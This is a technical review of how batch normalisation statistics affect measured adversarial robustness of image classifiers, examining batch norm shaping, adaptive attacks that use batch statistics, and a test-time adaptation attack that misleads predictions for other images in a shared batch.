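Batch statistics can cancel part of an attack. If an attack adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every value in a channel, the batch mean also rises by $\Delta$ and the normalised values do not change. If the network instead used a stored mean and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the mean would stay fixed and every normalised value would move by $\Delta/\hat\sigma$.

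But this only works if most of the batch is adversarial. Awais and colleagues used batches of 128 perturbed images. In the earlier invented example, clean values have mean 0 and variance 1, and adversarial values have mean 1 and variance 2. An activation of 1.0 normalises to 0 in an all-adversarial batch. If a single adversarial image arrives with 127 clean ones, the same activation normalises to 0.98, close to the 1.0 that clean statistics would give. An attacker who submits one image at a time would therefore avoid nearly all of the correction.

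### The statistics the attack used

The network has to normalise with one of the two sets of statistics when it computes the gradients PGD needs. Awais and colleagues do not state which set it used while PGD generated the images, and the two possibilities support different conclusions.

If PGD optimised the images against the network with population statistics, then testing them with batch statistics was a transfer attack on a different function. Accuracy would then rise even if batch statistics gave no real protection. This setup is quite possible, since *Efficient ConvBN Blocks for Transfer Learning and Beyond* (2023) describes crafting adversarial examples in eval mode, with stored statistics, as the common technique for both FGSM and PGD.

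If the attack instead used batch statistics whenever the network did, it faced the same function that made the predictions, and the gain is better evidence of robustness. The gradient then contains terms that an eval-mode attack never sees. Let $h_i$ be one of the $m$ values in a channel, $z_i$ its normalised value and $\sigma_B$ the batch standard deviation. Ignoring the small constant $\epsilon_0$, the effect of another value $h_j$ on $z_i$ is

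$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h_j} = -\frac{1+z_i z_j}{m\,\sigma_B} \qquad (j \ne i).$$

When a network normalises with statistics from the current batch, each image slightly affects the predictions for the others. These effects can add up across a batch, so an attacker can change the prediction for one image by perturbing the others. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) uses this dependence to attack networks that adjust themselves to incoming data. Normalising with stored statistics removes the dependence, because the other images in the batch no longer affect the calculation.

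One comparison suggests that the swap did more than correct inaccurate statistics. Awais and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks without normalisation, which have no stored averages, and these reached 29.0% accuracy under PGD. If inaccurate averages were the whole problem, replacing them should bring a batch-normalised network to roughly the same level, but it reached 46.6%. A transfer attack would explain the excess, but the networks also differ in clean accuracy and training settings, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

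Walter and colleagues tested this more directly by passing adversarial images through an ordinarily trained ResNet20 until the stored statistics described those images, changing nothing else. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the network's error was 99.8% before the update and 99.6% to 99.9% after it, depending on whether they had first reset the old averages. Smaller limits gave the same result. Similarly, when Xie and Yuille fine-tuned the batch normalisation layers of a normally trained ImageNet network on adversarial images, its accuracy under 2,000-step PGD was 0%.

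These tests contradict the claim that networks are vulnerable because their averages come from the wrong kind of image. They do not reproduce the swap exactly, because refitted statistics are fixed, so a new attack can shift the activations again, whereas batch statistics change with each attacked batch.

Refitting the normalisation statistics works much better against image corruption that does not adapt to the network than against an attacker, who can compute a new perturbation against the new statistics. When Wu and Johnson refitted an ImageNet network's statistics on photographs with added Gaussian noise, its error on such photographs fell from 64.4% to 52.5%. For images with altered contrast, the error fell from 40.8% to 33.1%.

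The swap also made less difference after adversarial training on both clean and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the relative gain in accuracy under PGD fell from 102% to 31%. This drop is expected under the inaccurate-statistics account, because the averages now include adversarial images. But the percentages exaggerate the drop. An adversarially trained network starts from a higher accuracy, so the same gain in points is a smaller percentage. If it started at 45%, for example, a 31% gain would be 14 points, compared with 23.5 for the normally trained network.

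Three years later, *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* (Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae, 2023), from the same group, again attributed the vulnerability to inaccurate statistics and proposed RobustNorm, a replacement layer. The swap shows that the choice of statistics has a large effect on measured robustness. But one can't tell how much of the gain would remain against an attacker who knows that choice without knowing how the attack computed its gradients.

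### Crafting training images in train or eval mode

Adversarial training raises the same issue at every step, because the program has to attack the network before updating its weights. The attack can run in train mode, which uses batch statistics, or in eval mode, which uses the stored ones. Either way, the program then uses train mode for the pass that updates the weights.

Researchers have done both. According to Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Mądry and colleagues crafted their images in train mode, while the TRADES code uses eval mode. Pang and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 with six architectures, using a limit of 8/255:

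| Network | Clean, train mode | Clean, eval mode | AutoAttack, train mode | AutoAttack, eval mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| SENet-18 | 82.2 | 84.1 | 48.7 | 49.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.4 | 86.3 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| GoogleNet | 84.0 | 85.3 | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| DPN26 | 83.7 | 84.6 | 48.5 | 48.3 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 52.2 | 51.9 |

Eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on every network and changed robust accuracy by less than half a point in either direction, which is too small to mean much. With TRADES and the WideResNet, eval mode improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.1 points at a perturbation limit of 0.031 but made no difference at the nearly identical limit of 8/255 (0.0314).

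Pang and colleagues prefer eval mode for generating attacks because a multi-step attack in train mode adds the statistics of every intermediate image to the stored averages, including the barely perturbed ones at the start. The averages that the network uses at inference then represent adversarial images less accurately.

The effect can be large. With a ten-step attack and PyTorch's default $\tau$ of 0.1, each training step updates the averages eleven times, and only the last update comes from finished adversarial images. Such updates supply about 15% of the stored value at the end of a step:

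$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.9^{11}} \approx 0.146.$$

The most recent 22 updates supply about 90% of the value, and they now come from two training batches instead of 22. In practice the blurring is milder than one would expect from the 15% figure, because images from the later attack steps already resemble the finished adversarial images.

It is less clear that blurring explains the difference in clean accuracy. Switching modes changes both which statistics the attack uses and whether it updates the averages. An eval-mode attack targets a slightly different function from the one the next training pass uses, so its images may be slightly weaker training examples, and weaker examples usually leave clean accuracy higher. Crafting the images with batch statistics while blocking the updates would separate the two explanations, but Pang and colleagues' comparison does not include that case.

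### The consistency rule

Wu and Johnson propose a general rule that a layer should compute its population statistics the same way it normalised features during training. They tested it on an object detector that applies the same layers to feature maps at five scales. The maps have different statistics, so the designer has to decide whether to combine them or treat them separately, both when normalising during training and when computing the population statistics. The last column of the table gives average precision, a standard score for object detection.

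| Normalisation in training | Stored averages | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Together | One set | 39.1 |
| Together | One per scale | 2.1 |
| Separate | One set | 34.1 |
| Separate | One per scale | 39.1 |

Both consistent choices worked equally well, and better than either inconsistent one. The simplest code produces the third row, because it passes each map through the shared layers in turn and every pass updates the same averages. Adversarial training has the same problem if a program alternates between all-clean and all-adversarial batches but stores only one set of averages.

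Matching the statistics used in training and inference is meant to preserve accuracy on the kinds of input a network trained on, and does not by itself make the network robust. In a normally trained network, the statistics match on clean images, yet the network is still easy to attack. Xie and Yuille matched them more closely in adversarially trained networks by using population statistics in the last part of training, and Awais and colleagues did so by using batch statistics at inference.

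When a network predicts with batch statistics, its answer for one image depends on the others in the batch. Wu and Johnson consider this illegitimate for most uses, but make an exception when a single input supplies the whole batch, as when a detector examines hundreds of regions of one photograph. Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025), in *DisCoPatch*, use the same idea to detect unusual images, filling each batch with patches of a single picture. An ordinary classifier receives one whole image at a time, so to predict with batch statistics, someone has to choose other images to put in the batch.

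## Batch norm shaping: adding clean samples to every batch

Batch norm shaping fills most of every batch with clean training images, which limits how far an attacker's image can move the normalisation statistics. Brian Zhang of Harrison High School in Indiana and Shiqing Ma of Rutgers University presented the method at the 2022 IEEE International Conference on Tools with Artificial Intelligence (proceedings pp. 591–598). According to the slides from their talk, their network was about as accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images as a normally trained one, and its accuracy under PGD was 81.6%, compared with 47% after standard adversarial training. The 81.6% probably overstates its robustness, because the attack used population statistics while the network predicted with batch statistics.

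### Three problems in ordinary adversarial training

Zhang and Ma point out that a network's decision boundary depends on its normalisation statistics as well as its weights, so the same weights give different classifiers with batch statistics and population statistics. They argue that this causes three problems in adversarial training.

Population statistics gathered from adversarial images do not suit clean ones. In the invented example from earlier, clean values in a channel have mean 0 and variance 1, and adversarial values have mean 1 and variance 2. After training on adversarial images alone, the layer has stored a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. An average clean activation of 0 then normalises to $-1/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.71$, and a ReLU would set it to zero. Zhang and Ma blame this mismatch for the loss of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe batch normalisation as a major bottleneck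 for clean accuracy because it models the different statistics of clean and adversarial images poorly.

The mismatch can't be the only cause, since Sridhar and colleagues' adversarially trained network did even worse on clean images without batch normalisation than with it. A network trained only on adversarial images is also never trained to classify clean ones, whatever statistics it uses.

Zhang and Ma call another problem the moving target effect. The attack looks for weak points in the decision boundary that the clean batch produces. Perturbing the images changes the batch statistics and therefore the boundary, so the network then trains on images that may no longer be close to its worst case.

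Suppose a network labels an image a cat when the normalised value in one channel is above 0.6. In a clean batch, the channel has mean 0 and variance 1, and a photograph of a cat has the value 0.8. Lowering that value to 0.4 would fool the network under the clean statistics. But if the attack lowers every image's value by 0.4, the batch mean falls to −0.4 and the cat's value normalises to 0.8 again. The network still classifies the photograph correctly, so it learns little from the attack. Real attacks push different images in different directions, so less of the perturbation cancels. However, Awais and colleagues found that adversarial images tend to shift the distribution of a batch normalisation layer's inputs. Batch statistics absorb any shift that the images in a batch share, so some of the perturbation may still cancel.

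The remaining problem is that this effect weakens multi-step attacks that use batch statistics. Each step moves the boundary that the next step has to cross, and Zhang and Ma argue that this makes the perturbation develop irregularly. They say that attacks are generally much stronger with population statistics, which stay constant during an attack.

The gradient partly corrects for this if the attack differentiates through the batch statistics, as standard software does in train mode. The gradient then accounts for how a very small change in the images affects the mean and variance, but PGD takes larger steps. With a step size of 2 and a limit of 8, four steps can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the permitted range.

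Pang and colleagues' comparison of train-mode and eval-mode attacks provides an independent check, because eval mode holds the statistics constant during the attack. If moving statistics seriously weakened the training attack, switching to eval mode should have made the networks more robust. Across six architectures, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack changed by between −0.56 and +0.06 points. Clean accuracy rose by one or two points, whereas a stronger training attack usually lowers it. The check is imperfect because the weight update still used batch statistics, so the function being trained differed slightly from the one being attacked. Even so, the results give little reason to think that irregular attack steps greatly reduce the robustness of networks trained with ordinary adversarial training.

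### How training works

Zhang and Ma address all three problems by perturbing only a small part of each batch. They divide the batch into $n+1$ equal parts and attack only the last. In their experiments $n$ was 3 and the batch held 64 images, so one training step runs as follows:

1. Draw 64 training images and set 16 of them aside for the attack. The other 48 stay clean throughout.
2. Pass all 64 images through the network, normalising every layer with the statistics of the whole batch.
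3. Apply one PGD step to the 16 images, using the gradient from that pass.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps. The batch statistics change slightly each time, but three-quarters of the images behind them are always clean.
5. Update the weights on the whole batch of 48 clean and 16 adversarial images, again with batch statistics.

This is a form of hybrid adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues had already put equal numbers of clean and adversarial images into each batch. Zhang and Ma made clean images the majority and kept them in the batch during the attack, so that the attack and the weight update use nearly the same normalisation statistics. They also added clean images to the batch at inference.

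### Why three clean images for each adversarial one

With $n$ clean images for each adversarial one, the adversarial fraction in the mixed-batch formula is $p = 1/(n+1)$. The batch statistics become

$$\mu = m_c + \frac{m_a - m_c}{n+1}, \qquad \sigma^2 = v_c + \frac{v_a - v_c}{n+1} + \frac{n\,(m_a-m_c)^2}{(n+1)^2}.$$

At $n = 3$, the mean moves a quarter of the way from its clean value to its adversarial one. The variance also moves a quarter of the way, and then increases by 3/16 of the squared difference between the two means. The table shows the results for the invented example, again using an activation of 1.0, which clean statistics would leave at 1.00.

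| Clean images per adversarial image, $n$ | Batch mean | Batch variance | Activation of 1.0 after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 1.23 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

At $n = 3$, the statistics are closer to the clean ones than to the adversarial ones, though the variance is still 44% of the way from the clean value to the adversarial one. A larger $n$ brings the statistics closer to the clean ones but leaves fewer adversarial images in each batch to learn from. A batch of 64 has 16 adversarial images at $n = 3$ and 8 at $n = 7$.

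The clean majority also makes the batch statistics shift less during the attack. The batch mean in this example can drift from 0 to 0.25, whereas it could reach 1 if the attack perturbed every image. In the cat example, lowering only a quarter of the batch by 0.4 gives a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 1.03, so the cat's value normalises to about 0.49. This is below the threshold of 0.6, so the network now makes a mistake it can learn from.

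More generally, if an attack adds $\Delta$ to every value in the adversarial part of the batch, the batch mean rises by $\Delta/(n+1)$. The adversarial values therefore end up

$$\Delta - \frac{\Delta}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\Delta$$

further from the mean than before. At $n = 3$, three-quarters of the shift survives. This is useful in training, where the aim is to expose the network to effective attacks. At inference it means that batch statistics undo only a quarter of such a shift. In the all-adversarial batches of Awais and colleagues, it would have cancelled completely. Batch norm shaping gives up most of that protection, so its robustness has to come mainly from what the network learned in training.

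### How the network predicts

Awais and colleagues recognised that predicting with batch statistics is impractical when large batches of input are not available. Zhang and Ma get round this by borrowing images from the training set:

1. Take the input to classify and add $n$ clean training images, chosen at random.
2. Pass all $n+1$ images through the network together, with batch statistics in every layer.
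3. Keep the prediction for the input and discard the others.

If the input is adversarial, the batch has the same 3:1 composition as in training, but if it is clean, the whole batch is clean and the statistics differ slightly from those in training. In the example, the mean is 0 instead of 0.25. This difference is half what it would be after training on half-and-half batches, and much smaller than after training on adversarial images alone.

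### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and Ma used the wide residual network and most of the training configuration from Mądry and colleagues. They trained for 80,000 steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and an attack step size of 2/255. They added batch norm shaping to both PGD adversarial training and TRADES.

They tested the networks with PGD, FGSM with its limit raised to 16, and two other standard attacks, Carlini and Wagner (C&W) and DeepFool. C&W uses numerical optimisation to look for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that causes a wrong answer. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as locally flat and moves the image towards the nearest part of it, repeating until the predicted label changes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

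| Attack | PGD training | PGD training with norm shaping | TRADES | TRADES with norm shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 86.9 | 94.2 | 88.8 | 94.4 |
| PGD | 47.0 | 81.6 | 46.2 | 81.7 |
| FGSM, limit 16 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 34.7 | 73.7 |
| C&W | 82.1 | 90.4 | 84.5 | 89.9 |
| DeepFool | 7.1 | 91.1 | 6.6 | 91.4 |

With both training methods, norm shaping raised clean accuracy to about 94%, the figure Zhang and Ma give for normal training, and raised accuracy under PGD by about 35 points.

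Differences in the training recipe are unlikely to explain a 35-point gain. Pang and colleagues list a batch size of 128 for Mądry and colleagues, twice what Zhang and Ma used. When Pang and colleagues tested a similar wide network, cutting the batch size from 128 to 64 lowered accuracy under PGD by about 2 points. A slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Such effects can easily obscure the difference between two good methods, but they are far smaller than the gain here.

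A more serious concern is that all four attacks used population statistics. The baselines also used population statistics to predict, but the norm-shaped networks used batch statistics. The table therefore compares direct attacks on the baselines with transfer attacks on the norm-shaped networks.

The DeepFool results fit this explanation well. DeepFool stops soon after an image crosses the boundary, and an image that has only just crossed one boundary can easily be on the correct side of another that lies slightly elsewhere. Of the four attacks, DeepFool did the most damage to the standard PGD-trained network, leaving 7.1% accuracy, but the least to the norm-shaped one, where accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 91.1%. FGSM with a limit of 16 is a much cruder attack, but it makes larger changes, and it did the most damage to the norm-shaped network. This pattern would be expected if the perturbations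 were misdirected and only the large ones still had much effect.

The C&W results are less informative about either method, because the attack as Zhang and Ma ran it was evidently too weak to measure robustness. Even the standard PGD-trained network kept 82.1% accuracy under C&W, less than 5 points below its clean accuracy, whereas DeepFool reduced the same network's accuracy to 7.1%.

Zhang and Ma also built an attack that uses batch statistics with the same 3:1 mixture, which reduced the accuracy of the PGD-trained network with norm shaping to 53.3%. The 81.6% figure is therefore best read as accuracy against an attacker who has the weights but assumes the network predicts in the usual way.

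The gain in clean accuracy is more certain because measuring it does not require an attack. Whether controlling the statistics produced the gain is less clear. Three-quarters of the images in each batch are clean, which would tend to raise clean accuracy in any network. Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet18 without batch normalisation also classified far more clean images correctly after hybrid training than after adversarial-only training, though at the harder perturbation limit of 16/255. Training a network without batch normalisation on the same 3:1 mixture could separate the two causes.

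However, Sridhar and colleagues' hybrid training performed poorly with ordinary batch normalisation. Zhang and Ma's result of 94.2% suggests that using mostly clean batches in training and batch statistics at inference can avoid this failure. The comparison is loose because the networks, perturbation limits and mixtures differ.

### Changing the ratio

Zhang and Ma varied the number of clean images per adversarial image separately for training and inference. They measured robust accuracy with the PGD attack from CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks.

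Networks trained with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images had low robustness whatever the ratio at inference. Training with two clean images per adversarial image gave the best robustness when there were one or three clean images per input at inference. But clean accuracy was only 92%, and robustness was worse when the inference batch had more clean images. Zhang and Ma judged training with three clean images per adversarial image to be the best choice overall. For networks trained with three or more, adding more clean images at inference generally made no significant difference, although a network trained with seven needed at least nine at inference.

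The result for the network trained with seven clean images per adversarial one is roughly what the mixed-batch formula would predict. In training, adversarial images made up an eighth of each batch. With three clean images at inference, an adversarial input makes up a quarter of the batch and moves the mean twice as far as in training. With nine, it makes up a tenth, slightly less than in training.

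However, matching the training ratio does not fully explain the results. A network trained with three clean images per adversarial one tolerated much cleaner batches at inference, but a network trained with two did not. The formula does not account for this difference, since the mean is only slightly further from its clean value at $n = 2$ than at $n = 3$.

The choice of attack also makes these results hard to interpret. If the CleverHans attack used population statistics, as the main PGD test did, the ablation measured how well perturbations transferred from one set of statistics to the other. Adding clean images at inference moves the batch statistics further from the stored averages, which could make a transferred attack less effective without making the network more robust. The best ratio against an attack that used batch statistics could be different.

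### Costs in training and use

In training, every attack step has to process the whole batch even though it perturbs only a quarter of it. Ten attack steps and one weight update require 11 passes over the 64 images, or 704 image passes, to train on 16 adversarial images. That is 44 passes per adversarial image, compared with 11 when the whole batch is adversarial. Each training step takes the same amount of computation in both cases, but the network is trained on a quarter as many adversarial images. Over 80,000 steps, it is trained on 1.28 million of them, or about 26 for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

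At inference, the network must process four images for each prediction, the input and three clean images, where an ordinary network processes one. Precomputing the clean images' activations would give only approximate results, because the input contributes to the batch statistics and so changes how every layer normalises the clean images. Classifying several inputs in one batch doesn't reduce the work per prediction if the 3:1 ratio is kept, since 100 inputs would still need 300 clean images.

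The network also needs access to training images for as long as it is in use. This is a small burden for CIFAR-10, whose entire training set takes up about 154 megabytes uncompressed. It could be a much larger problem in the applications Zhang and Ma give as motivation, which include face recognition, criminal identification and loan authorisation. The training data there would be people's photographs or personal records, which an operator might not be allowed to keep on every device that runs the model.

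Predictions also depend on which clean images the program happens to draw. Suppose that a channel's average value varies from image to image with standard deviation $s$. With $n$ independently drawn clean images and one input, the choice of clean images makes the batch mean vary with standard deviation

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{n+1}\,s.$$

At $n = 3$ this is about $0.43s$. In a training batch, the 48 clean images out of 64 contribute $\sqrt{48}/64 \approx 0.11$ times $s$, so the statistics are four times noisier at inference than in training. An image near the decision boundary could get different labels on different draws.

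Zhang and Ma probably had much less of this noise in their tests. They generated 100 adversarial images per batch, so at 3:1 each batch would also hold 300 clean ones. The clean images would contribute a variation of about $0.04s$, a tenth of the variation for a single input batched with three clean images. Accuracy could therefore be lower for someone who classifies one image at a time.

An operator could reduce the noise by averaging the predictions over many draws, but each draw takes four image passes. Classifying many inputs together would also make the statistics more stable, but each user's result would then depend on other users' images.

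The ablation suggests that a network trained at 3:1 would also work with more clean images per input. With 63 clean images, the input supplies only 1/64 of the batch mean, so the statistics are nearly those of the clean images alone. An operator could then compute the statistics once, store them and classify each input by itself. This would remove the extra computation, the need to keep training images and the variation between draws. But the network would again use fixed statistics, and an attacker who obtained them could compute gradients in the ordinary way.

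## How batch-dependent defences fare against informed attackers

Batch norm shaping loses most of its apparent gain over ordinary adversarial training when the attack uses the same kind of statistics as the network. Zhang and Ma's network kept 81.6% accuracy under a PGD attack that used population statistics, but 53.3% under an attack that used batch statistics. Predicting with batch statistics also creates a risk that ordinary classifiers do not have, because one person's images can change the results for other people whose images are in the same batch.

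### Attacking the function that makes the prediction

Nobody can try every permitted perturbation, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. A weak attack misses perturbations that would have fooled the network, so the bound it gives is loose.

Let $f_P$ be a network that predicts with population statistics, and let $f_S$ be the same network when it predicts with the statistics of a batch that contains the input and a set $S$ of clean images. In their main tests, Zhang and Ma searched for perturbations that raised the loss of $f_P$, then counted how many of them fooled $f_S$. The result is an upper bound on the robust accuracy of $f_S$, but it provides little information about perturbations that fool $f_S$ and not $f_P$. The same limitation applies to the experiment in which Awais and colleagues swapped the statistics, if their attack used population statistics.

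Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, measured how misleading it can be to test a defence with images crafted against only the underlying classifier. One defence, AID-purifier, adjusts each image before classification so that a second network no longer recognises it as adversarial. The underlying classifier, which was already adversarially trained, kept 49.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. When they passed images crafted against that classifier through the full defence, accuracy was 56.0%, an apparent gain of almost 7 points. When they attacked the full defence directly, accuracy was 43.8%, so adding the defence had made the classifier less robust.

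A test can also fail because of gradient masking, which *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) describes as a defence looking strong because it conceals gradients while leaving the underlying vulnerability in place. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But every pixel is within 8 units of a value at which the rounding changes, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 units can still alter what the classifier receives. The standard remedy is to run the real defence when computing the prediction, but replace the rounding with a smooth function, often the identity, when computing the gradient.

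Randomness causes a related problem. If a defence draws random numbers for each prediction, a gradient from one draw may be a poor guide to the next. The attacker can instead average over $K$ draws. For a defence that adds random clean images, the averaged gradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(f_{S_k}(x), y\big),$$

where $S_k$ is the $k$-th random set. Each PGD step then follows $g$, which favours perturbations that work for most draws. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

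An attacker with full knowledge of how a defence predicts designs an adaptive attack using whichever of these techniques suit that defence. Croce and colleagues applied such attacks to nine defences that do extra optimisation on each input at inference. All nine were less robust than reported. Four had less than half their reported robustness, and another four made the underlying network less robust. For a method that removes perturbations with a generative model, accuracy fell from a reported 69.7% to 33.7% when they computed the exact gradient and averaged it over 200 random runs.

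Of the nine defences, the one by Mao and colleagues is the most like batch norm shaping, as it also uses other images to process each input. Its reported robust accuracy of 63.8% came from attacks on the underlying network. An attack on the whole defence, averaged over 16 draws, lowered this to 58.4%, slightly below the underlying network's 59.4%. Fixing the random seed lowered it to 56.4%, so randomness had accounted for about 2 points. Croce and colleagues used batches of 50 images instead of the original 512, which may have weakened the defence, though they could reproduce the reported accuracy with the smaller batches.

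Normalising with batch statistics does not in itself mask gradients, because the mean and variance change smoothly with the input. Attacking a norm-shaped network properly therefore requires no special technique beyond putting the right images in the batch and, if their draw is unknown, averaging over possible draws.

### Batch norm shaping under attack with batch statistics

Zhang and Ma built such an attack. It computes gradients using the statistics of a batch with three clean images for each adversarial one, the same mix the network uses when it predicts. The table compares the network's percent accuracy under this attack with its accuracy under their ordinary PGD test.

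| Network | PGD with population statistics | Attack with batch statistics at 3:1 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.0 | 61.4 |
| PGD training with norm shaping | 81.6 | 53.3 |
| TRADES | 46.2 | 53.3 |
| TRADES with norm shaping | 81.7 | 54.2 |

The switch lowered the accuracy of each norm-shaped network by about 28 points. For the PGD-trained one, that is about four-fifths of its apparent gain over ordinary adversarial training. When the attacker also knew exactly which clean images the network would add, accuracy was about 51%.

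The 61.4% for the ordinary PGD-trained network is hard to interpret because Zhang and Ma do not state which normalisation statistics it used for prediction under this attack. If it used population statistics, as in the other tests, then the batch-statistics attack targeted the wrong function and the relevant figure is 47.0%. In that case, norm shaping would have raised robust accuracy by 4 to 6 points with PGD training and by 8 points with TRADES.

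If the ordinary adversarially trained network instead predicted with batch statistics, the comparison reverses. Adding clean images at inference would have made that network 61.4% accurate under a direct attack, and training with norm shaping would have reduced its accuracy to 53.3%. The method's only useful part would then be its prediction step.

The first reading seems more likely. Zhang and Ma list a single clean accuracy of 86.9% for the ordinary network, close to the 87.3% that Mądry and colleagues measured with normal inference. A network trained on all-adversarial batches would probably have a different clean accuracy if it predicted with statistics from clean batches. But the 86.9% could easily be repeated from an earlier test, so this isn't strong evidence. Testing both networks with both kinds of statistics, each time with a matching attack, would settle the question.

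Even on the first reading, the gain may be smaller than 4 to 6 points. If Zhang and Ma are right that attacks are stronger when the statistics stay constant, the ordinary network was tested against stronger attacks.

### What an attacker would know, and what remains untested

Zhang and Ma considered two attackers who know all the training images. Only the stronger one also knows which of them the network will draw. For CIFAR-10 the weaker attacker is realistic, because the training set is public. The stronger one is realistic if an operator always adds the same images and someone discovers them.

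Drawing new images for every prediction denies the attacker that knowledge, but averaging makes up for much of it. Ten PGD steps with 16 draws per step require 160 gradients. Each batch holds four images, so the whole attack processes 640 images, which takes little time on a modern graphics processor. The attacker may also be able to submit the same image again and wait for a favourable draw. If the network classifies an adversarial image correctly on 90% of draws, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten attempts is

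$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

Whether that matters depends on the application. For example, a system that admits someone after one successful face match is exposed to repeated attempts unless it limits them. A test that classifies each image only once would not detect this problem.

The slides from Zhang and Ma's talk list five kinds of attack, but not AutoAttack. They do not mention averaging gradients over random draws or report any attack that works without gradients. Croce and colleagues recommend gradient-free attacks to check whether a defence is really more robust than the underlying network.

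The reported tests may also differ from use on single images, because Zhang and Ma's large test batches probably kept the statistics nearly the same from draw to draw. Knowing the exact images should then help an attacker only a little, which is consistent with the small fall from 53.3% to about 51%. With one input and three clean images, knowing the draw would help more, and averaging would be more necessary.

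AutoAttack can't be run as is on a randomised network, and RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses it, excludes such networks, along with those that optimise anything at inference. But a tester could assign each test image three fixed clean images, which would make $f_S$ a deterministic function with usable gradients. The attack would then have to keep those three images in the batch at every step. Running AutoAttack on the population-statistics network and transferring the results would not be enough, because AutoAttack by default returns the original image whenever it fails, so many of the "attacked" images would be clean. For one of the nine defences, this mistake raised measured accuracy from 52.2% to 60.9%.

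The test is worth running because hybrid training with a single set of normalisation layers did badly under AutoAttack in Sridhar and colleagues' experiments. But they used a perturbation limit twice as large and made predictions in the usual way, so Zhang and Ma's network may not do as badly.

For comparison, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed AutoAttack results for the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, which date from 2018 to 2024. The 98 CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation limit of 8/255 average 53.4% robust accuracy. The best, a much larger network than Zhang and Ma's, reaches 75.3% with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. On ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255, 30 models average 46.7% and the best reach about 64%.

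An accuracy of 81.6% would put Zhang and Ma's 2022 network 6 points above the best of these models, which is reason enough to suspect the test. In Croce and colleagues' experiments from the same year, no ordinary network kept more than about 64% accuracy under a gradient attack on CIFAR-10. The figures of 51% to 53% are close to the RobustBench average, but AutoAttack would probably lower them. Zhang and Ma's clean accuracy of 94.2%, however, is similar to the 93.7% average of the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models.

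### When test inputs share a batch

The attacks described so far alter the image that the network misclassifies. When a network computes statistics from a batch of inputs, an attacker can also cause errors on other people's images without altering them.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with the distribution invading attack. Test-time adaptation means adjusting a trained network to the inputs it receives, for example when a camera starts producing foggy pictures. The simplest version replaces the stored normalisation statistics with those of the current test batch. Other versions also update some of the network's parameters, usually the scale and shift, using a loss that needs no labels.

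The attacker chooses a victim image in the batch and a wrong label for it, then controls a few other images in the same batch. With $X_m$ for the attacker's images and $B$ for the whole batch, the aim is to solve

$$\min_{X_m}\; L\big(f(x_{\mathrm{victim}};\, \mu_B, \sigma_B^2),\; y_{\mathrm{wrong}}\big).$$

The victim's pixels never change. The only route from the attacker's images to the victim's prediction is through $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$ in each layer. The attack works as follows:

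1. Pass the whole batch through the network, with batch statistics in every layer.
2. Compute the loss between the victim's prediction and the chosen wrong label.
3. Change the pixels of the attacker's images by a small step that lowers this loss.
4. Repeat from step 1.

A small share of the batch can have a large effect because the attacker's images may be extreme. Suppose the benign values in a channel have mean 0 and variance 1, and 10 images in a batch of 200 have values with mean 5 and variance 1. The mixed-batch formula with $p = 0.05$ gives a mean of 0.25 and a variance of

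$$1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 5^2 \approx 2.19.$$

A benign activation of 1.0 now normalises to $0.75/1.48 \approx 0.51$, about half its usual value. The next layer computes its own statistics from the altered activations, so the effect can build up through the network.

Wu and colleagues used batches of 200 images from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which are standard datasets with added noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions. The attacker knew the network's parameters and could see the other images in the batch, but not the training data. In the main tests, the attacker's images could contain any valid pixel values. The table gives the share of trials in which the victim received the wrong label the attacker chose, for networks that only replaced their normalisation statistics.

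| Data | Attacker's images out of 200 | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5 |

Updating parameters as well gave little protection. With 10 malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against all five methods that did this, even though it did not account for the updates. The malicious images did not have to look strange either. With perturbations limited to 8/255, 32 of them were enough for nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C.

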